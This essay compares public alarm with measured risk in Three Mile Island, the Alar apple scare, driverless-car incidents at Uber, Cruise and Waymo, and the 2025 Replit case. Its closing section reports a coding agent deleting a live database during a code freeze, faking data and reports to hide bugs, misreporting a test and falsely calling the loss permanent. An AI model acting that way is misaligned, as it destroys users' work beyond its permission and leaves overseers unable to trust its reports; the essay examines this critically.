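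The reporting on radiation was much worse. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the government task force that examined it called it "abysmally inadequate" and complained of improper comparisons and factually impossible statements. Readers who cannot tell whether a dose is large get little comfort from an official who calls it safe. People had also stopped believing the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, which was slow to confirm bad news in the first days. The number of reassuring sentences in the coverage is therefore a poor measure of how reassured people felt.

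### What people concluded

Walker gives results from national polls that asked about nuclear power before the accident and again in the week after it.

| Poll question | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of building more nuclear plants (New York Times–CBS) | 69% (July 1977) | 46% (April 1979) |
| Approve of a nuclear plant in own community (New York Times–CBS) | 55% (July 1977) | 38% (April 1979) |
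| Support building more nuclear plants (Harris) | 57% (October 1978) | 52% (April 1979) |

The New York Times–CBS poll suggests a collapse in support, while the Harris poll suggests a modest dip. The New York Times–CBS surveys were 21 months apart, so some of their 23-point fall may have come before the accident. Harris had asked only six months earlier. Differences in wording may also matter, but the accident could well have reduced support by much less than 23 points. In a Gallup survey that April, 65% still opposed closing every operating reactor.

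Opinion changed more slowly near the plant. In April 1979, 69% of local residents approved of how the government had managed the emergency, but by the following March only 32% did. In between, congressional staff gave reporters transcripts of the NRC's closed meetings, in which Hendrie compared himself and Pennsylvania's governor to blind men "staggering around making decisions". Official inquiries also condemned the agency. The physical danger had passed months before, so residents seem to have lost trust because they learned more about how officials had behaved.

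Some of their distrust proved justified. Investigators later found that supervisors at the undamaged reactor next door had cheated on their licensing exams, and Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over false leak tests done before the accident. The undamaged reactor did not restart until October 1985.

The public overestimated the accident's harm to health. Measurements had shown by May 1979 that the radiation doses were small, yet people went on remembering the accident as a catastrophe. Two children's books published in 2002 placed it in series on disasters alongside the sinking of the *Titanic* and the attack on the World Trade Center. The experts, however, underestimated the accident's severity because they did not know that half the core had melted. Walker thinks they would have recommended a full evacuation if they had known.

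After Three Mile Island, people were largely justified in changing their minds about how likely such accidents were. The industry and the NRC had considered a major accident virtually inconceivable, and commercial reactors still had a short operating record in 1979. Slovic would assign high signal value to this kind of event.

It was sounder than most people could have known. In 1977, a very similar chain of events had begun at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak in time by closing another valve. The same year, the engineer Carlyle Michelson drafted a report explaining how a misleading water reading could lead operators to think the core had enough coolant. The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, received drafts but did nothing effective with them. The most amplified reactor accident in American history therefore followed a serious case of attenuation,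 in which news of a near miss and a written warning reached the right organisations but did not spread beyond them.

People's fears were less justified when they carried over from one reactor to a very different one. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 released about 7 million curies of iodine-131. It had no containment building able to withstand a severe accident, and its design allowed a runaway reaction that the physics of American commercial reactors prevented. Even so, 55% of Americans in a CBS poll thought an equally severe accident was likely in the United States.

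### What the accident improved

The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. It found that the operators' training was shallow, their control room was confusing, and everyone responsible had focused on the machinery and neglected the people who ran it. The commission made 44 recommendations. A proposal to halt new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of its members, and Carter rejected the commission's call to replace the NRC's commissioners with a single administrator.

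The NRC made many practical changes after Three Mile Island. It installed a direct telephone line to each operating plant, stationed full-time inspectors there, and required clearer instruments and more simulator training. It created an office to collect reports from plants across the country, so that staff would notice warning signs like the earlier incident at Davis-Besse. It also told state and local governments to plan for direct radiation exposure out to about ten miles and contaminated food out to fifty. From August 1980, it would not approve a new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan.

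The electricity companies also began to police one another. Their chief executives had realised that an accident at one badly run plant could ruin even the companies with good records. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. INPO sets standards, inspects and rates plants, and presses the managers of weak ones to improve, a method that one scholar called "management by embarrassment". Industry leaders also hoped INPO would keep the government out of their management. In 1987, when the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators routinely slept on duty, INPO persuaded the board of the company that owned it to replace the company's top executives.

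American reactors produced power 50–60% of the time in the 1970s and 70% a decade later. Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure fell markedly after the mid-1980s. Some of this improvement must have come from growing experience with the technology rather than from the reforms. Some reforms also may not have lasted. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that Republicans in Congress set out to weaken nuclear regulation in the 1990s. Still, the changes addressed failures that investigators had found, and better training and a system for sharing warnings very likely helped.

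An event can lead to useful reform even when the public overestimates the harm it did. After Three Mile Island, people feared radiation, but the most valuable changes concerned training, communication and management, because investigators had time to trace the causes before the main rules took effect. When judging a later incident, it makes sense to ask whether each new rule addresses an identified cause, separately from whether the alarm was proportionate.

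### Did the accident end reactor building?

Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States fell sharply before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which casts doubt on the many accounts that blame the accident for the end of nuclear construction there. According to Walker, American utilities ordered 44 reactors in 1973 but only 11 from 1975 to 1978. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* counts two orders in 1978. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

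Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Their earlier article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, gives the reasons. Electricity demand grew about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but about 3% a year after the oil shocks. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, and from 1974 they had between 27% and 41% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, a severe problem for plants so expensive to build. Costs also rose and projects ran late in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in those years.

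The other 60% of cancellations came after the accident, which probably contributed to some of them. New safety rules added to the cost of unfinished plants. Plants started in 1973 and 1974 took unusually long to complete, perhaps because the rules arrived when changes were hardest to make. The accident may also have prevented a recovery in the 1980s, and the figures on earlier cancellations don't rule this out.

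Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, go much further. They argue that the accident halted the growth of the US reactor fleet, and that the lost nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. Their paper starts from the goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000. But by 1978 the Department of Energy had already cut its forecast to at most 500, and perhaps only 200, so much of the expected growth had disappeared before the accident. The accident most likely deepened and prolonged a decline already well under way. Any case where a famous failure seems to have ruined an industry is worth checking for an earlier decline.

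### Alar

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that growers sprayed mainly on apples to keep the fruit on the tree and make it firmer and redder. It breaks down into a substance called UDMH, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer because of tumours in laboratory animals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), created in 1970, inherited the chemical's 1963 approval.

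Officials and companies were worried about Alar years before most Americans had heard of it. *All About Alar*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, says the EPA proposed a ban in the 1980s and then backed down. *The True Story of Alar, Part 2*, from an environmental newsletter, reports that the agency's scientific advisers found the animal studies concerning but too weak to show how large the risk was. It adds that seven of the eight had been paid consultants to the chemical industry or to organisations it supported. By 1986, the baby-food maker Gerber was refusing apples treated with Alar, and in 1988 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study chemicals in children's food, according to HuffPost's *The True Alar Story II*.

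Uniroyal, which made Alar, was meanwhile running a two-year animal study. After seeing interim results, the EPA ordered a phase-out on 1 February 1989, to finish by the end of July 1990. This date comes from *An Unhappy Anniversary* by the American Council on Science and Health, a critic of the scare. The EPA also wrote to growers that long-term exposure would cause cancer in 50 per million adults who regularly ate apples, and that the danger to children was greater. SourceWatch's *Alar and apples* describes the adult risk as 50 times what the agency considered acceptable.

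The NRDC then published *Intolerable Risk*, a report on pesticides in children's food. It estimated that about one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer. The group's public relations firm gave the story exclusively to CBS's *60 Minutes*, which broadcast it on 26 February 1989 against a backdrop of a red apple with a skull and crossbones. The presenter, Ed Bradley, called Alar "the most potent cancer-causing chemical in our food supply". The NRDC had planned to repeat its message in so many outlets that ordinary shoppers could not miss it. The actress Meryl Streep also started a campaign group.

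Much of the NRDC report's content was lost as the story spread, as happened with the messages in Moussaïd and colleagues' chains. The report covered many pesticides, including some that affect the nervous system, and criticised the slow process for removing dangerous ones. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III* argues that the broadcast's emphasis on Alar led people to think the report was only about Alar.

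Shops and schools removed apples, and parents rang poison-control centres. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, according to figures Kuran and Sunstein cite, and the Department of Agriculture set aside $15 million to buy surplus apples. In May, the EPA proposed cancelling all food uses of Alar. Uniroyal stopped selling it for food in June, and the EPA announced the final cancellation in November in *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989).

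### Was the apple scare excessive?

Kuran and Sunstein treat Alar as a clear example of an availability cascade. An advocacy group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), took tentative results, extrapolated them to millions of children and publicised the most frightening figure. After that, no official wanted to tell worried parents to wait for more research. The EPA estimated one cancer per 111,000 children and later revised this to one per 250,000, a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar did not cause cancer in mice and was not dangerous to people. Kuran and Sunstein add that higher apple prices might lead children to eat less fruit, which could do more harm than Alar did.

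Kuran and Sunstein describe the EPA as joining an "alarmist bandwagon" after the broadcast, but they leave out that the agency had already ordered a phase-out of Alar. The EPA held its position after the panic had passed, stating in 1992 that long-term exposure to Alar posed "unacceptable risks to public health", as the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Six years later, David Rall and Philip Landrigan argued in the *Washington Post* that the case against Alar had rested on solid science, a view that Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote.

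The disagreement over Alar is partly about the key study in mice. Most of the male mice died early from the toxicity of the doses, according to the ACSH, and the EPA admitted that such high doses made the study questionable. Scientists had to extrapolate from those animals to children eating far smaller amounts. Investigators at Three Mile Island could at least measure the radiation, but no one could observe the cancers that Alar might cause.

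Better animal studies would still not settle how much risk is too much. The EPA's lowest estimate is four cancers per million children, compared with about 240 per million in the NRDC's. Four per million is a nearly negligible risk for one family, but the NRDC's figures imply that between 20 and 26 million children were exposed, so even the EPA's lowest rate would mean roughly 80 to 100 cancers. Many people would find that unacceptable for the sake of a firmer, redder apple, even if they accepted all of the EPA's numbers.

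It is also unclear what the scare achieved. If the EPA would have completed its phase-out anyway, the panic removed Alar about a year early at great cost to growers, many of whom had done nothing wrong. If the EPA would have backed down, as the NRDC says it had before, Alar may have left the food supply only because of the broadcast. Either way, the case for banning Alar was much stronger than the case for pouring juice down the drain. The EPA was concerned about the risk from eating treated apples over a lifetime, and one glass of juice would have added almost nothing to it.

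The growers sued CBS and lost because they could not prove the broadcast's statements false, but the court did not find the statements true. The NRDC's lawyer, Al Meyerhoff, told the Los Angeles Times that journalists who fear crying wolf may end up "crying sheep", keeping quiet about real dangers because critics have attacked them. HuffPost was publishing defences of the NRDC's report more than fifteen years after the broadcast. Anyone who calls a newer incident overblown should expect the claim to be just as hard to settle, and should specify whether the complaint is about the estimated risk, the rule that followed or the public's behaviour.

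## Driverless cars: Uber in 2018, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

Driverless cars are AI agents that work on public roads, and their risk is easier to judge than Alar's. Nobody could count the cancers that Alar might have caused, which is one reason the argument about it never ended, but operators of driverless cars log how far they drive, and American regulators require reports of their crashes. For at least one company, Waymo, researchers can compare the public's reaction to an incident with a measured crash rate. That was not yet possible in March 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in what was apparently the first such death.

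### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Three days later, Tempe police released dashboard video in which Herzberg seems to emerge from darkness just before the impact. The police chief had already suggested that any driver would have struggled to avoid her.

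The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, came to a different conclusion. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that street lamps lit the road and that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported that the software never recognised her as a jaywalking pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to expect people outside crosswalks.

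About 1.3 seconds before the collision, the system determined that the car needed to brake hard, according to KQED's *Safety Agency*. But Uber had restricted emergency braking to keep false alarms from making the car lurch. It had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking (Roads & Bridges, *NTSB determines probable cause of Uber automated test vehicle crash in Arizona*, 2019). That left Vasquez to brake, but the NTSB found that she was "visually distracted throughout her trip by her personal cellphone", as Laing reported in the Detroit News.

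The board called that distraction the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and weak government oversight. According to Transport Topics, the board listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs, as another contributing factor. Early accounts that described the crash as unavoidable had left out nearly all the factors Uber could have changed.

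Arizona had encouraged companies to test driverless cars there by regulating them lightly. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Governor Doug Ducey's oversight committee met only twice and that the state had collected no safety information from the companies. Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing and called the death "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Uber had already stopped its tests everywhere. The suspension applied only to Uber, so Waymo kept driving in Arizona, although Toyota and Nvidia chose to pause their tests.

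Ducey acted long before the investigators finished, but the death alone was strong evidence against Uber's programme. Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles by then, and the American death rate is a little over one per 100 million miles. If the cars had been as safe as average human drivers, the chance of a death by that point would have been about 3%. It was weaker evidence about self-driving cars in general, because several companies were testing and a first death at any of them was less surprising than one at Uber in particular.

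The public seems to have drawn the general conclusion anyway. Surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, found that the share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% late that year. It rose to 73% in April 2018 and was still 71% a year later. Herzberg's death seems to have reversed a trend towards acceptance, though fear stayed below its early 2017 level. Some of the rise may have come from a fatal crash in California five days after her death, involving a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that a human driver has to supervise.

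### The federal crash-reporting order

When Herzberg died, California already required companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions, but no national rule did. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report a crash if the automation was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

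In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain that the order at first covered any physical contact. One company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold closer to the level of damage that a human driver would have to report to the police.

NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and order recalls, and its investigations of driverless cars came to rely heavily on them, as Fortune (2024) reported. Because NHTSA publishes the data, outsiders can also look up crashes that no journalist covered. However, the order does not require companies to report their mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless miles, so the public cannot calculate the others' crash rates per mile.

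News coverage is a poor substitute for the collision reports that California requires. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those reports with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which draws on media stories. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly correlation between the two was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes incidents outside California and Teslas under human supervision. Even so, someone who followed the news would have learned very little about when California's test cars were crashing more often.

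### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. As Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* recounts, the impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

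The Cruise car should have stayed still, although pulling over after a crash is often sensible. Staying still is not always safe either. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes how Cruise and Waymo cars stopped and waited for instructions in confusing situations, which was usually only a nuisance but could occasionally be dangerous. A Waymo in Arizona later ran over a teenager's foot and stayed where it was for more than eight minutes.

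The next day, Cruise employees met officials from the city, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless permits. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what they had said. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first of these meetings. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video without explaining it. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

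Cruise also told journalists that a human driver had caused the crash and that its own car had braked, but it did not say that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders had fixated on correcting reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also omitted the dragging.

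The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the complete video at their first meeting.

The missing information probably harmed Cruise more than the crash itself did. The DMV let Cruise's cars keep running for three weeks after the crash and stopped them once it believed that Cruise had withheld information about it. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked the company only to halve its fleet. Still, the dragging was a serious failure and might have led to restrictions even if Cruise had described it openly.

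Regulators had good reason to care so much about Cruise's misleading account of the crash. They judge a driverless car largely from video, logs and reports that its operator supplies, so misleading them about one crash casts doubt on what the company has told them about all the others. Metropolitan Edison lost the public's trust in much the same way at Three Mile Island. In 2024, Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. GM also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to Crisolago in Moneywise.

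Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Uber resumed testing nine months after Herzberg's death and sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and GM kept Cruise going for 14 months after the dragging. Teoh and colleagues therefore overstate the effect of the crashes in calling them "sufficient" to shut down the two programmes. Both programmes were losing a great deal of money, and the crashes made the expense harder to justify. The American nuclear industry was similarly losing orders before Three Mile Island.

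The dragging also did not visibly make Americans more afraid of driverless cars. AAA found that 68% of drivers were afraid to ride in one in early 2023, before the incident, and 66% in early 2024. Fear was already widespread, and the news about Cruise may have damaged the company's reputation more than the technology's.

### Waymo's viral incidents and the freeway ban

After Cruise collapsed, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was by far the largest American robotaxi operator. Videos of its mistakes now spread regularly. In January 2025 a passenger, Mike Johns, became briefly famous for filming his Waymo circling an Arizona parking lot while he worried about missing a flight. Fortune (2025) reported that Johns said he would go back to Lyft or Uber. That October a Waymo ran over KitKat, a much-loved nine-year-old cat in San Francisco, and in December a power cut in the city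 left Waymos stopped at intersections.

The frightened passenger, the dead cat and the blocked junction differ widely in seriousness. All three are real problems, but the statistic Waymo most often cites leaves them out because it counts only injury crashes. In January 2026, however, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation.

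Waymo started taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The following May, a rider posted on X that he had thought he was about to die as his Waymo swerved around trucks, entered a closed road and drove away from police, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying*. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide that month. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. The rider's post had therefore drawn attention to a recurring problem. After making changes, Waymo began restoring freeway service in late July.

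On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, and a video of this spread widely. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, and announced the decision six days later.

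The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency's main reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The viral video may have added to the pressure, but the DMV's case did not depend on it. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

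As of 18 November the ban was still in force, and the DMV had given no date for lifting it. Waymo must first show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, though it was still testing there with specialists behind the wheel. It was providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

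### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's defence rests on its own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It calculates that its cars were in about 180 injury crashes over that distance, 82% fewer than the 1,020 or so expected for average human drivers in the same areas. It also calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, carried out the closest independent check. They removed duplicates from the 1,692 records that all companies filed under the Standing General Order from 2021 to 2024, leaving 977 incidents. They then dropped cases that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.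 The answer was yes or possibly for only 22%, and 64 of those crashes involved Waymos with no driver.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the main results, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
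| Crashes counted | Those with a reported injury | Those a person would typically report to police |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's figure. But it found that the difference varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where IIHS had little data. Waymo's analysis found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Both analyses include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

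Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against the federal reports, but they can't check its mileage, and IIHS used the same mileage data. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Waymo argues that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used a stricter comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers.

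Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a record built up over years may not describe the cars on the road today. Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its driverless miles since the end of 2024, which weakens this criticism. Still, a single faulty update could make the whole fleet more dangerous before the average reflected it.

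Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in only about three fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so a fleet could have none by chance.

Both analyses leave out freeways, which is their most important limitation for the California dispute. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its driverless cars did not use freeways during the period IIHS studied. The 82% figure therefore cannot show that the DMV was wrong to ban Waymo from freeways.

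### Can a safer driver deserve a ban?

A robotaxi fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious weakness in one situation. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them in a work zone. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has 82% fewer crashes than humans outside work zones but ten times as many in them. The fleet then has about 18 crashes elsewhere and ten in work zones, or 28 in all. That is 72% fewer than the human drivers had, but keeping the fleet out of work zones would prevent more than a third of its crashes.

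After Waymo's failures, it was reasonable to restrict its cars without waiting for an injury. The cars share software, so a fault in one is likely to appear in many, whereas a human driver who misreads a barrier usually does so alone. A shared fault may explain why three Waymo cars entered the same closure on the same day. Crash statistics also leave out a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone, even if it misses a worker by a foot.

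The recurrence was stronger evidence than any single incursion because it showed that Waymo's fix had not fully worked, whatever the average crash rate. Waymo had identified the problem and changed its cars before returning them to the freeway.

There is also a reasonable case against the ban. Nobody was hurt on Route 101. Human drivers enter work zones too, sometimes with fatal results, and the DMV did not publish a comparison of how often they and Waymo's cars do so. Passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may travel with a human driver who is more likely to crash. Waymo's figures imply that every million miles of city driving moved from its cars to average human drivers would add about three injury crashes. If the advantage is similar on freeways, a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents.

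Reimer would set the bar much higher than the human average and thinks that robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand. That may be what the public will demand. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, has likewise argued that statistical claims are not enough to win public acceptance. But requiring that level of safety before allowing the cars at all could lead to more harm. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that modelled different dates for introducing driverless cars and found that waiting for a much safer system would allow more harm than introducing a slightly safer one early.

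People can know the failure rate and still disagree about whether it is too high. Understanding AI calculated that about 60 run-ins between driverless cars and San Francisco's fire department amounted to fewer than one per 60,000 miles, and presented this as reassuring. Most human drivers probably never have a run-in with firefighters, and a reader replied that someone driving 10,000 miles a year would have one every six years at that rate, which the reader considered quite a lot.

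For failures like these, a narrow rule makes more sense than a verdict on driverless cars as a whole. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that in April 2026 the state announced rules letting emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. The freeway ban was also narrow, because it removed Waymo's cars from freeways, where they had repeatedly failed and had no published crash rate, while leaving them on the city streets where they have a long and good record.

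On the evidence available in November 2026, the DMV's restriction was justified, but anyone who concluded from it that Waymos are generally more dangerous than human drivers was mistaken. The case for keeping the restriction will weaken if Waymo can show that its cars now respond correctly to closures. Waymo could publish its freeway miles, the number of work zones its cars encounter and how often they enter one by mistake. The DMV could say how low the rate of mistaken entries has to be for it to lift the restriction.

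## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

When Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, nearly everything the public learned came from Lemkin's posts, many of which quoted the agent. By contrast, California could check Waymo's freeway failures against a federal recall report as well as a viral video.

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell software by subscription. He was trying "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) covers his posts day by day. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

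The next day he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with fake data and reports, and had misreported a software test result. Then he found that it had deleted his app's live database, which held contact records for executives and companies. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without his permission. But he had given the order only in the chat, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it.

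The agent wrote that the deletion was permanent. On 19 July Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had restored the data. He kept using Replit, and on 20 July he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on such a tool. By his account, the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

### What the agent did and what it wrote about itself

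The evidence for the central facts goes beyond the agent's own account, but other details have much weaker support. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X. PulseAugur's *Replit enhances AI coding with safer deployments and enterprise data integrations* quotes a Replit blog post acknowledging that its apps had until then "used a single database for both development and live customer data".

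| Claim | Where it came from | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin's posts | Masad confirmed it |
| Test and live data shared one database | Lemkin's later account | Replit's blog acknowledged it |
| The agent was wrong that nobody could undo the deletion | Lemkin's posts | Replit's documentation described the rollback feature |
| The database held 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies | The agent's messages | Lemkin repeated the figures |
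| The agent "panicked" when its queries came back empty | The agent's messages | None |
| The deletion rated 95 out of 100 for severity | The agent's messages | None |

Lemkin drew out much of the confession himself. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked the agent to confirm that it had deleted the database without permission, had it score its own behaviour, and then pressed it to explain what had happened. A language model asked to explain an earlier action will produce a plausible explanation, which may not describe the real cause. One reader made this point in the comments under the article, adding that the models' training text contains plenty of excuses for failure. The agent had also just been confidently wrong about the rollback, which is a good reason to doubt its other statements. Replit could check its logs for the empty queries,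 but the logs would not show whether the agent had panicked.

The Stack, a technology news site, was sceptical of Lemkin too. It pointed out that he had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" overstated what was a hastily built pet project. Without the prompts and the full sequence, it is hard for outsiders to judge how clear his instructions were. These objections do not undermine the main claim, since Masad accepted it.

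### From X to the general news

The story reached general news outlets within a week. Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July, and Masad replied on 20 July. The Register's report and the summary on the technology forum Slashdot, *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*, both mentioned the successful rollback. Business Insider and Fast Company ran the story on 22 July, and Fortune (2025) followed a day later. On Reddit, a post saying that the agent had "wiped a company's code base" and lied about it gained 5,875 upvotes, according to the newsletter Audience Intelligence.

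The most dramatic words in the coverage came from Lemkin and the agent. Lemkin's first post about the deletion said that Replit "goes rogue", and he also accused it of lying. "Panicked" was the agent's word. Some outlets quoted and attributed this language. For example, heise online's *Artificial intelligence* put "lied" in quotation marks and attributed it to Lemkin. Others used it as their own description, including CPO Magazine, whose *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* said that the AI "went rogue".

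As the story spread, its facts changed more than its wording. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that the agent had deleted an "entire code base", and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* repeated this in August. A code base is the program itself, but Lemkin had lost the records the program used.

The explanation for the fake data also changed as the story was retold. In Lemkin's posts, the agent was inventing data to hide bugs before he discovered the deletion. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reported that the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion. This version linked faults that had been separate in Lemkin's posts. Lemkin's later account for SaaStr encouraged this reading by also describing an attempt to conceal the deletion.

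The data's recovery was the most poorly reported part of the incident. Fortune reported it, but Tom's Hardware did not, and NDTV mentioned only that Replit had backups. CPO Magazine wrote that the agent had "irrevocably" deleted all of Lemkin's work. Analytics India Magazine also called the deletion irreversible and cited "the AI's own logs" as confirmation, treating the agent's false statement as evidence that the data could not be recovered. The OECD entry, whose text is labeled "AI generated", still refers to "permanent data loss". Anyone relying on these accounts would think the incident was much more severe than it was.

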